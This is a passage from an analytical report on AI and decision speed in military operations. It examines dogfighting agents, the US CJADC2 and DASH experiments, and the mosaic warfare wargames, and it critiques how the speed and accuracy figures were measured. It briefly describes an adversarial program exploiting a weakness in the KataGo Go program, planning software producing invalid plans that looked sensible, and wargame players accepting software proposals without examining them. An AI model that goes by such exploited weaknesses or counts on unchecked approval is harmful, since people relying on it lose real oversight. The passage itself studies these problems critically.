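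Nobody has shown publicly that an agent can cope with an enemy who feeds its sensors false data. StarCraft and Dota hide information from players, but their designers limit how an opponent can deceive. In Dota, OpenAI also excluded items that let a player control extra units, including decoy copies of a character.

Small errors can also change the result of a single fight. When Lockheed Martin's team ran the same agent on two kinds of processor, the outputs differed by about a millionth. Repeated fifty times a second, that difference sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by rounding the numbers. An agent that loses one fight this way may win another, so its overall record might hardly change.

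Agents can also lose billions of practice fights without harm, but an enemy who can study a finished agent can practice against it just as safely. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, and their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned its method and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. If an enemy found a similar weakness in an air force's drones, overnight updates like those of the X-62A would help, provided enough drones returned with a record of what went wrong.

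Aggressive attacks are safer against a lone opponent than they would be in war. Falco could concentrate on one aircraft because no other could appear behind it. Its attacks were still risky, and it lost four of its 20 fights against Lockheed Martin's agent. An air force might accept that loss rate for cheap drones but not for crewed jets. DARPA plans to test several aircraft together. In 2025, Nilsson expected simulated trials of two AI-assisted Gripens against two crewed opponents.

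The contests provide the least evidence about when to hold fire. Every other aircraft in the simulator was an enemy, and any aircraft inside the cone took damage automatically, so Falco never had to choose whether to shoot. The crew of the Vincennes had enough time to hit the Airbus but misjudged what it was, and an agent that flies perfectly could make the same mistake.

The delay from requiring a pilot's approval to fire matters more at short range. Suppose a pilot takes two seconds to approve a shot. In the head-on gun attack, the opportunity lasts 1.5 seconds, so the pilot would have to approve in advance or miss it. Two fighters 50 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second would move only 1.2 kilometres nearer in those two seconds. At that distance, software can fly the aircraft while a person still decides whether to fire.

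## US field experiments that timed the kill chain

A dogfight has one decision-maker on each side, but an attack by a larger force passes through many people, any of whom can delay it. Since 2019 the US armed forces have tried to shorten that process under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services and allied forces. The CJADC2 experiments have produced some of the most quoted figures about AI and speed in war, but few of them come with a clear starting point, a measured baseline and a count of trials.

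### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

In September 2020 the US Army staged the first Project Convergence, a series of mock engagements set in 2035, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The engagements centred on Firestorm, software that matches weapons to targets. Major General John George, whose command developed much of the technology, described the sequence to Warrior Maven.

1. A drone's software recognises a possible target.
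2. The drone sends the information across a radio network.
3. Firestorm works out which weapon is the safest and best choice for that target.
4. A person orders the weapon to fire.

Army officials claimed this cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They counted from when a sensor collected the data to when a weapon received the order to engage, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). They also said the time depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through.

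Other versions of the figure measure different intervals. Before the Yuma event, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said the process had taken "less than 20 seconds" in earlier experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. He counted until the artillery opened fire, which includes the gun crew's work. The U.S. Army gave 32 seconds for Firestorm, counting only the time needed to get information back to the soldier.

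An early Fox News report said the time fell from "as much as 20 minutes down to as little as 20-seconds in some ...". This compares the slowest old case with the fastest new one. If the old process took four to 20 minutes and averaged 12, and the new one took 20 seconds to nearly three minutes and averaged a minute and a half, this comparison would show a sixty-fold improvement, but the average would have improved only eight-fold. The report gives no average or number of attempts. The claim's wide circulation adds little support, because Fox News and The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* printed the same passage about the test almost word for word.

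The Army had also prepared for the event more thoroughly than a unit in combat could. U.S. Army's *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army* credits hundreds of people and eight months of work. Even so, Roque (2020), who watched several hours of it for the defence publisher Janes, saw multiple misfires. The targets stood on the Army's own range, so the 20 seconds does not include the search for a hiding launcher crew. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, one of the organisers, acknowledged this narrow aim, telling reporters that they had come to speed up information between sensor and weapon, not for a precision-fires exercise (Fox News, *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020*, 2020).

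Whether this process was the limiting step depends on the target. A shell fired at something 30 kilometres away spends more than a minute in the air, so once the process takes 20 seconds, the flight takes longer. Cutting the process from 20 minutes to 20 seconds could still make it possible to hit a truck that stays for ten minutes, provided that somebody had found the truck.

The experiment also changed who handled the decision. According to The National Interest, target coordinates previously went through lengthy procedures at a higher headquarters before reaching a weapon, but at Yuma they went more or less directly, with a person still approving the shot. The Army therefore cut some of the 20 minutes by leaving out a headquarters and some by having software do the matching. To separate the two effects, it would have had to test Firestorm with the headquarters still involved, and also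 send coordinates straight to the gunners without Firestorm. If leaving out the headquarters saved most of the time, the Army could have achieved most of the reduction with a better radio and a rule change.

### Howitzers, parking lots and days of warning

The Air Force began similar trials in December 2019 under its Advanced Battle Management System, the programme that was to be its part of CJADC2. In the second trial, in September 2020, an Army howitzer in New Mexico shot down a target drone standing in for a cruise missile, using data sent over a network shared by several services. Decision time can be the limiting step in such a defence because a cruise missile stays within a howitzer's reach only briefly. But one interception on a test range shows only that the links can work. Measuring the time they save would take repeated attacks with and without them, preferably including some jamming.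 More than two years later, *Battle Management* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, still found that the department and the Air Force "continue to define" their efforts.

The Global Information Dominance Experiments, which US Northern Command started in December 2020, tried to save time much earlier in the process. Software searched satellite images, radar data and other reports for changes, such as more cars than usual in the parking lot of a foreign base, and alerted analysts, who could direct a satellite to look more closely. By the third experiment, in July 2021, all eleven US combatant commands were taking part. General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command, said the gain was days of warning, while others described gains of minutes. He said most of the information already existed, but nobody had been able to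 go through it in time.

If so, analysis was the limiting step, and days of warning would help a commander more than any time saved at the moment of firing. Judging the claim still requires a false-alarm rate. Suppose the software watches 1,000 sites and wrongly raises an alert at 1 percent of them each day. Analysts would receive about 3,650 false alerts a year, alongside perhaps one or two real ones. They would either spend the saved time checking alerts or learn to ignore them. VanHerck's experiments also had no enemy filling parking lots to mislead the software, which a real enemy would soon think to do. The tools served theatre headquarters and Washington, which have days to act on a warning. A company commander would gain little from knowing that a port is busier than usual.

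### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, began its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020. The exercises used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video and puts images, possible targets and available weapons on one screen. The best-known result is a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, that about 20 people using Maven came close to matching the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

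The hundred-fold saving in staff compares two groups that did different jobs. The 2003 cell worked in a war, with civilians near its targets and an enemy who moved. The corps ran exercises on American ranges two decades later, with better networks and computers. The 20 people also do not include the engineers who maintained the software or the people who labelled images to train it. A fair comparison would give the same target list on the same day to a corps staff with Maven and to one without it.

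The corps set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each to attack a target or dismiss it. With 20 people, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per look. The time for checking matters because the software recognised objects less accurately than the soldiers did. According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024, the corps's soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to under 30 percent in snow.

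Maven has since been used in war, which provides other ways to judge it. Of the exercise results, the saving in staff may matter more than the saving in time. Large command posts are easy targets, as Kott warned, and a headquarters of 20 people is easier to hide and move. Maven would then help a corps headquarters survive, which is a reason to have a capable headquarters but not a reason for it to choose targets that its brigades could choose themselves.

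### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each sprint, several companies and one military team spend about two weeks writing software for part of the job of an air battle manager, who follows the air picture on screens and directs aircraft and other units. The Air Force breaks the whole process of command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each of the first three sprints covered one of them. A later event, called MASH, combined the three.

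| Event | What the software did | People alone | With software | Accuracy claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable | No time published | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Chose weapons for targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but some options not viable |
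| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis not finished |

Nearly all these figures come from officers who run the series or from Air Force press releases. All four events used simulated combat against a generic "red" side. The published accounts contain no mention of the red side trying to jam the data or plant false tracks.

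*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account of the first sprint, reports that battle managers fought one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The second time, they handled more than twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. Changing the scenario prevented people from repeating remembered answers, but because everyone used the software second, the results also include any effect of practice. The Air Force could have measured that effect by having half the crews use the software first.

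### How much faster, and at what?

There are at least three estimates of how much faster the software was than people in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the series, told reporters that the software produced a list of options in eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used these figures to calculate that the software was 400 times faster per option. It was 120 times faster per list, regardless of length. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. One participating airman recalled the unaided process taking about ten minutes, rather than 16.

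Claude's two figures leave out the time a person needs to check the software's answer, though he was clear that someone must check it. If checking each option takes one minute, checking all ten brings the total to ten minutes and eight seconds, only 1.6 times faster than the human process. If the battle manager instead checks options in order and stops at the first good one, and 70 percent are good, the expected total is about a minute and a half, which is ten times faster than the human process.

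The 70 percent is one company's result. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports the Air Force's claim that one change to the algorithm would have raised it above 90 percent. That may be true, but engineers who find a fault by studying their errors on about 20 problems will usually do better on those problems than on new ones, so the next test will give a more reliable figure.

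The errors were hard to spot. In an example Claude gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible on the screen but fails when the weapon cannot detect its target. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time for checks and balances, and expected later versions to do better.

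The number of options causes another difficulty. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem but had only three. The software ranked its recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so in practice a person would look at only the top few. The person still approves the attack, but the ranking has eliminated almost all the alternatives, much as Richard and colleagues feared when they described software acquiring decision rights.

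### The 97 percent result

DASH 3 required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. The problems ranged from ordinary ones, such as planning an airstrike, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced its options in under a minute, and that they were valid twice as often as people's.

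The account doesn't give the number of problems, the number of options rated or how judges decided what was valid. It also compares the best tool with typical people. Seven teams built software, and picking the winner afterwards favours the machine because the top score partly reflects luck. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against typical people. The reported time is not quite consistent either, since Ohlund said the software was up to 90 percent faster, which would cut the 19-minute baseline to just under two minutes.

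Ohlund volunteered several caveats of his own to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
- The experiment used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and weapons data that the participants normally work with.
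- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents shortly beforehand. People forgot parts of them under pressure, and the software did not.
- The company with the 97 percent score had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.
- None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The first three conditions probably lowered the human score, so a trained staff working with its own data should do better than 48 percent, though nobody tested how much better. Still, a staff in a war might well face an unfamiliar problem with a new briefing, and software that stores every missile's range would help it.

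The fourth caveat is that the clock started after the company had prepared the data, and somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the weapons, forces or orders changed. Outside the laboratory, preparing the data may be the slowest part. Companies in DASH 2 had already struggled to bring different sources into one format. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command and control programmes, listed incompatible data formats among his hardest problems.

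DASH 3 also provided little evidence on whether the developers had fixed the fault with clouds. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, but a plan could still mistakenly send an infrared weapon into cloud without inventing any facts.

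How well people catch such mistakes depends on how well they know the subject. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. If software offers him a plan built around a Navy destroyer and a satellite, he can't easily tell whether it will work. Human checks are therefore weakest on unfamiliar problems, where a staff might most want the software's help. Sending the naval part of each plan to a naval officer might be a better safeguard, though it would use up some of the minutes saved.

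Ohlund's distinction between a human in the loop and on the loop also differs from the usual one. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he said that with a human on the loop, the computer recommends, sorts and sequences, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". That person is still in the loop by the ordinary definition, since nothing happens without approval. An officer who hears that the Air Force is moving people "on the loop" may therefore think that it is letting software fire unless somebody objects.

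### Where the minutes go

Generating courses of action is one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing a plan that units can carry out. If the other 12 took five minutes each, software that cut this step from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process from 79 minutes to 61, or by 23 percent. The Air Force hopes to build tools for the remaining steps.

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) linked three of them. Software from different companies passed results along a chain, using a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to connect them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the order.

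1. The first tool recommends what could be done about a target, such as jamming its radar.
2. The second ranks the weapons or units best able to do it.
3. The third adds what the chosen unit needs along the way, such as refuelling aircraft or cover from air defences.

Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one team's recollection, and the team had practiced for another week by then. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said early results showed a significant acceleration, but the analysis was still under way.

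Sochia's five- or six-fold gain is close to DASH 1's seven-fold gain and far below DASH 2's 400-fold gain. The smaller figures describe people and software finishing a job together, while the 400-fold figure describes the software's computing time. The smaller figures are therefore a better guide to how much sooner a commander's order will go out.

These tools also do not shorten the wait for approval from other organisations. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out an attack in space or cyberspace, and said the battle manager's job is to "package the options for the general". A plan that includes jamming a satellite may therefore take one minute to write and then wait for approval from a general, and perhaps from another command's general as well. The series originally aimed to help people at the level of a radar crew, but the more its tools combine the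 forces of different services, the more they serve a senior headquarters, because only a senior headquarters has authority over all those forces.

Another DASH in the summer of 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew and changed the rules of engagement during the fight. Henley's article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no timing results. Ohlund said in the article that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those will be harder to score, because a plan that runs out of fuel is clearly invalid, but it is much less clear whether a plan that takes a bad risk is.

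### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's newer programme, Next Generation Command and Control, replaces a collection of separate systems with one shared data layer that every level of a division can read. The 4th Infantry Division began live-fire exercises with a prototype in autumn 2025, and the 25th Infantry Division is testing another. In Osborn (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Division says the division now moves faster than it could before, with information going up to the commanding general and decisions going back down to the tactical level.

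He gives no baseline. The article appeared on a military technology site and quotes a manufacturer's promotional essay at length. It first gives the reduction as minutes to milliseconds, then a few lines later as minutes to seconds. Milliseconds are plausible for passing a message between two computers, but not for a person to read it. Neither figure includes the time a person takes to approve a strike, and the Army still requires that approval.

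A shared layer of data can serve either a headquarters or a unit, but it also tempts commanders to micromanage, as Matei and Reed recognised. The Army would learn something about where authority should sit if it ran the same exercise twice with identical data, once with brigades free to fire on what they see and once with division approval required. Sharing data also brought security problems, as an early review showed. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned in an internal memo that the prototype could not control who saw what, and rated it a very high risk. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems.

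Research on planning tools for this programme is at an early stage. In *AGAMOTTO*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute, Corbett (2026) says that current command systems lack simulations that would let a commander try out courses of action during an operation. He is developing one, and reports potential benefits and practical constraints from early experiments. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) found it hard to assess how mature such systems are because armed forces disclose little about them.

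### What the auditors found

In February 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks declared that CJADC2 had reached a "minimum viable capability", a software industry term for the simplest usable version (GovCon Wire, *3 Progress Areas as DOD's CJADC2 Enters 2025*). But GAO (2025) found that six years after the effort began, the services were pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. It thought this approach would deliver the capability much more slowly, if at all. GAO recommended that the department create a framework to guide investment and measure progress, because it had none.

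Without agreed measures, each service can time whichever part of the process suits it. The Army can measure from detection to an order and the Air Force from a problem to a list of options, but neither figure shows whether an Army battery can now fire at a target found by an Air Force sensor sooner than it could in 2019. A common measure would have to track the same targets across services, from first detection to the result of the strike, and include failed attempts.

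GAO also found that the department did not share lessons from experiments with everyone who needed them, as ExecutiveGov summarised, and that excessive classification hindered data sharing. The Air Force avoided the classification problem in DASH by using unclassified data, which let companies and allies take part but weakened the comparison with trained staffs. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) examined exchanges with allies, only one of the strategy's five lines of effort. The officials who lead CJADC2 told GAO that the problems it had identified were beyond their purview.

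## Mosaic and decision-centric warfare in study games

CJADC2 mostly tries to connect the ships, aircraft and brigades that the US armed forces already have. A more ambitious proposal, mosaic warfare, would replace some of them with many small units that software can combine differently for each task. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office published the idea in August 2017 in *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”*. Tom Burns, the office's director, and his deputy, Dan Patt, had coined the name.

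According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Exploring ‘Mosaic Warfare’ Concept Amid Evolving Adversary Technologies*, Timothy Grayson, who succeeded Burns, explained mosaic warfare by contrasting mosaic tiles, which can make many pictures, with jigsaw pieces, which each fit only one way. Magnuson's *Mosaic Warfare* describes how a commander would pick crewed and uncrewed systems from a list and assemble them into a force for one job.

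### From a few large units to many small ones

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) give the fullest account of the concept in *Mosaic Warfare*, a DARPA-funded study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. They present mosaic warfare as one form of decision-centric warfare, which aims to give one's own commander more options, faster, while confusing the enemy's commander. They expect cheap sensors to make hiding almost impossible, so they want to disrupt the enemy's orientation, a step in Boyd's decision cycle, rather than rely on concealment. The enemy would see the drones but could not tell which were sensors, which were decoys and which were about to strike.

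The study proposes, for example, replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels, or a pair of fighters with one fighter that directs missiles and drones. The benefit comes from multiplication:

possible kill chains = sensors × command posts × weapons

Two fighters that share no data offer two kill chains. A package with four sensor drones, two command posts and five missiles offers 40 (4 × 2 × 5), because any drone can work with any command post and any missile. If the enemy destroys one drone, 30 remain. If it destroys both command posts, none remain, so Clark and colleagues would let units change roles during an operation.

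They also argue that simple units are easier to update. While the United States spent 30 years developing the F-22 fighter, the Soviet Union and then Russia fielded six generations of the air defences it had to beat.

### Human command and machine control

No staff could keep track of thousands of combinations, so the concept depends on software. The process for destroying missile launchers near a tunnel, for example, runs as follows.

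1. The commander enters the task, with its place, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The software lists the units that the commander can currently reach, and the commander chooses which of them it may use.
3. Those units send bids that state their distance, condition and abilities. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app matching drivers with passengers.
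4. The software simulates combinations and proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander accepts one, or changes the task and runs the software again.
6. The chosen units carry out the task and report back. If they lose contact, they estimate where the others are and what they are doing.

In decision-centric warfare, a person decides what to do and software works out who does it and how, subject to approval. This divides authority differently from both centralization and delegation. Clark and colleagues reject a single theatre commander with the whole picture because they expect jamming to cut parts of the theatre off from each other. They also doubt ordinary mission command, because a junior officer who loses contact with headquarters has no planning staff and will probably fall back on familiar tactics that the enemy can predict. Software would do the staff's work for that officer.

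Each officer would also command whichever units they could communicate with, so the boundaries between commands would move as links failed and recovered. The software would divide a large force into cells, each under its own commander, and so would influence which officer commands a drone as well as which drone does the job. Control of a dozen drones could pass from one officer to a neighbouring one without any general ordering it, which would make it hard to establish afterwards who was responsible for them.

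A 2021 study from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, proposes giving command to the qualified person with the most links to other units. That person can pass on orders but may not have the best view of the target. An enemy that tracks radio signals may also find a busy command post before quieter ones.

### Keeping options open

The Hudson study's main idea is an "optionality advantage". In ordinary planning, a commander picks the course of action most likely to succeed and releases the remaining units for other work. In decision-centric warfare, the commander keeps several courses of action possible for as long as possible and tries to close off the enemy's. In the Hudson Institute's *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War*, Clark and Patt argue that the side with more options will probably choose better ones sooner, while its opponent loses time preparing for all of them.

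In this scheme a commander can use fast planning to commit later. Suppose a launcher will drive off in ten minutes and a missile needs four to reach it, so the order must go out by the sixth minute. If planning takes five minutes, the commander has to start after one minute with whatever is known by then. If software plans in one minute, the commander can wait until the fifth minute, perhaps long enough for another drone to check whether the launcher is a decoy. Faster planning would then improve accuracy, whereas using it to fire earlier would give up the chance to check.

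Keeping options open also reduces efficiency, since units held back for a second plan are not helping with the first. The Hudson study accepts this loss. It also warns that an enemy could corrupt software that learns without supervision by staging feints and letting certain attacks succeed until the software recommends those attacks.

A second 2021 study, Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, uses a fictional operation to show how a force might recombine existing units. A fictional example can show that the idea is coherent but cannot test it against an alternative. The 2020 study had tried to make that comparison.

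### Three games set around 2035

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a network of radars, air defences and long-range missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war across the Indian Ocean. In each game, two teams played separately against the same enemy.

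| | Traditional team | Mosaic team |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Those in current US plans, projected forward | Traditional units plus many small ones, with about the same total capability |
| Organisation | One team that arranged itself as it liked | One command cell above three planning cells, each with a third of the small units |
| Planning | Players chose the units and tactics | Software offered three courses of action per turn |
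| Number of players | Fewer | More |

The designers assumed that the Pentagon had redirected about $100 billion of its procurement spending up to 2035 to pay for the small units. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting. The designers scripted the enemy's moves, and a control group decided whether to change the script in response to a team's actions. The control group also calculated the results, using a model that involved no chance.

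The Mosaic cells issued orders sooner than the Traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Players called the software's proposals "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment. The Mosaic side also carried out more separate actions at once.

In the third game, both teams wanted to attack everywhere at once. The Mosaic team began with many risky attacks, concentrated on the main missile sites, then spread out again to stop the enemy recovering. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The Traditional team lost several expensive units early, switched to one attack at a time, and was still trying to weaken the missile force in the last phase. The Mosaic team lost more units, but they were mostly small or uncrewed, and the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as those the Traditional team lost.

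The gap in the number of actions narrowed in that game because some Traditional players had played before and now let their subordinate ships and aircraft work out their own tactics. Delegation therefore recovered part of the advantage without any software. It stopped working when losses mounted and the players felt they had to plan in detail again, and their fifth turn took so long that they had no time for a sixth.

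### What a concept's authors can learn from their own game

Clark and colleagues did not claim to have proved their case, and their study contains most of the material for a critique. They designed the force, the software, the enemy's script and the scoring. Patt had helped invent the concept at DARPA, which funded the test, and Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) had already called for a fundamentally new approach to warfare. This does not make the results false, but people who believe in an idea tend to choose assumptions under which it works. The games assumed that engineers had solved the concept's four main technical problems: supply, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles.

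The two teams differed in too many ways to tell from the games what made one faster. If one cell plans four actions in 40 minutes, three cells plan 12 in the same time, even if none of them thinks faster. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the extra players may have inflated the number of actions, but note that a smaller team also has fewer people to consult. Extra players cannot explain why each cell planned faster, but each cell had only part of the problem to solve, because the command cell had already divided up the missions.

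The teams in the games also differed in both force and planning method. A better design would have added a traditional force with the planning software and a force of small units with a human staff. If the software had sped up the traditional force as much, the Pentagon could buy the software and keep its destroyers. Clark and colleagues concede that a better planning tool might have helped the Traditional team, but think the team would still have had to assemble its forces by hand.

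The scripted enemy is the most serious gap, because the theory is about confusing an opponent and nobody was playing the opponent. The designers scored each package of units by the natural logarithm of its number of possible kill chains, so the package with 40 scores about 3.7 and a single self-contained fighter scores zero. Mosaic packages scored much higher, but almost automatically, because they have more small parts. An enemy commander might be no more confused by 40 possibilities than by ten. The study states that it did not establish whether complexity made the enemy's decisions worse.

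The games were still useful for finding out how people work with such software. Players wanted to know which links a plan depended on, how the units would move and what each unit contributed, and an engineer could use that list.

Later uses of the results have been less careful. Clark's *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a December 2021 symposium, cites the games as evidence of faster decision-making at scale without repeating these limits. His Hudson colleague Timothy Walton writes in the slides for *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration* that the games "revealed" that optionality improves the pace of operations. A War on the Rocks article on wargaming recommends keeping a record that lets planners trace errors in early games before those errors shape the requirements for later experiments.

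### Communications, supply and cost

The concept needs less communication than a central headquarters does, since each unit only has to reach a neighbour that can relay its messages. But bidding still requires radio messages, and every transmission helps an enemy locate the sender. The units' systems must also be compatible. The games assumed they were, although *DARPA: Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 1958-2018* mentions reports that even the F-22 and F-35A, the US Air Force's most advanced fighters, could not share data stealthily. Clark and colleagues point to airborne relays and to a DARPA program that translates between incompatible systems, but translation does not help against jamming. If two cells lose contact, each must rely on a model of what the other is doing, and nobody will discover errors in that model until the link returns.

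Small vehicles carry little fuel and cannot repair themselves. The games avoided this problem by treating small units as expendable once they had arrived, and by using scenarios that lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles. Clark and colleagues suggest storing supplies nearby in advance, predicting needs with software and carrying small units forward on large ones. Relying on large carriers brings back part of the weakness the concept was meant to remove, because an enemy that cannot make sense of fifty drone boats may be able to find the ship carrying them. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that supply needs more research.

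The comparison of losses is favourable but incomplete because it covers only the price of the platforms lost. A real force would also have to pay for the transports, relays and software that small units depend on. However, the study proposes changing only a small part of the force, and many of the lost units were uncrewed, which may matter more to a government than their price.

### Trust in the software's choices

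The designers wanted to know whether commanders could trust the software, and the players accepted most of its proposals. The study reports this as encouraging, but it also reports that players accepted the proposals "without significant question or analysis", partly because the simplified software gave them so little to examine. Accepting proposals in this way resembles automation bias. Players also chose between plans using a single score, which the designers say was not a true measure of the force's capability.

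Commanders need to reject bad plans as well as accept good ones. The game's designers could have tested this by including a flawed plan among the three and counting how often players noticed it. In the Air Force's later DASH trials, real planning software produced flawed plans that sent infrared weapons into cloud.

The rules of the game also gave the commander a veto and a choice of aims but no direct say over the means. A player who disliked all three plans could change the task and try again but could not write a plan, because the designers wanted to prevent players from returning to old habits. Clark and colleagues expect real commanders to check the software closely at first and to accept more of its advice as its record improves. They also admit that repeated attempts to get a better plan would use up some of the time saved.

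### Whether more options win battles

An enemy with enough weapons may not need to work out what each unit is for. In an invented example based on Hughes's salvo model, disabling three destroyers that can each stop 12 missiles and survive one hit would take 42 missiles. Disabling forty undefended drone boats, at one hit each, would take 40, so the enemy could fire at everything it saw. Supporters could answer that it would then have spent its missiles on cheap boats, which is a good argument if the boats are in fact cheap and the enemy cannot replace its missiles quickly. But the advantage would then come from attrition rather than from confusing the enemy.

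Clark concedes some of this, writing that when a government's survival is at stake, its leaders are more likely to turn to attrition, and that the killing power and survivability of each unit could then be as decisive as information. That limits the theory to wars in which one side would rather stop than keep fighting. The 2020 study adds that an opponent might see a scattered, shifting force as a sign of weakness or of a coming attack, and strike first.

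### What the Pentagon adopted by 2026

The armed forces adopted the small units more readily than the new way of commanding them. In slides, Walton counts the services' plans for dispersed operations and the shift towards more and smaller ships and aircraft as progress, but calls reforms of command and institutions the most important changes. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time.

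The Pentagon also abolished its joint process for approving requirements, which Clark and colleagues had criticised for buying equipment to fill predicted gaps. According to War on the Rocks, each service now validates its own requirements against problems that the joint staff sets. This may make it easier to buy a simple drone with no fixed role, but it does not ensure that a Navy drone can work with an Army missile battery.

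The closest publicly known counterpart to the study's control system is probably the chain of tools in the Air Force's MASH event. With those tools, a general still approved any plan that used another command's forces, whereas in the study's games each cell could commit every unit it had been given.

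## Wargames and experiments on speed, judgement and escalation

The designers of the mosaic games scripted the enemy, so those games could not show how a live opponent reacts when one side speeds up. In other wargames, people have long played both sides, and since about 2023 researchers have also given the commanders' roles to language models, AI systems that produce text. Psychologists have tested how well people check a machine's advice.

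### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that simulated a war in the Gulf in 2007. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on superior information to defeat an enemy quickly. Van Riper, the Marine general who later complained that others had reduced Boyd's ideas to four steps, commanded the Red side. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, partly by launching attacks from commercial ships.

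In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper gave his reasons for striking first. The Americans had publicly adopted a policy of preemption, moved large forces into the Gulf and sent him an ultimatum with a deadline, and his two attempts to open talks had failed. The day before the deadline, he flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and the Americans did not react.

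Red deliberately used primitive communications. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights. Van Riper gave mission orders to subordinates who knew him well, and described his method as "in command and out of control". The exercise controllers had assumed that once the Americans destroyed Red's main links, Red would switch to cell phones and satellite links that the Americans could intercept. They dropped the assumption only after Red briefed them.

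Red won by finishing its decisions before the Americans started theirs, not by completing decision cycles faster, since its couriers were slow. Twelve days before the deadline, the Americans' own analysts had judged that Red was practising to hit one valuable ship with missiles from several directions at once. The Americans did not act on this warning, which in Boyd's terms is a failure of orientation.

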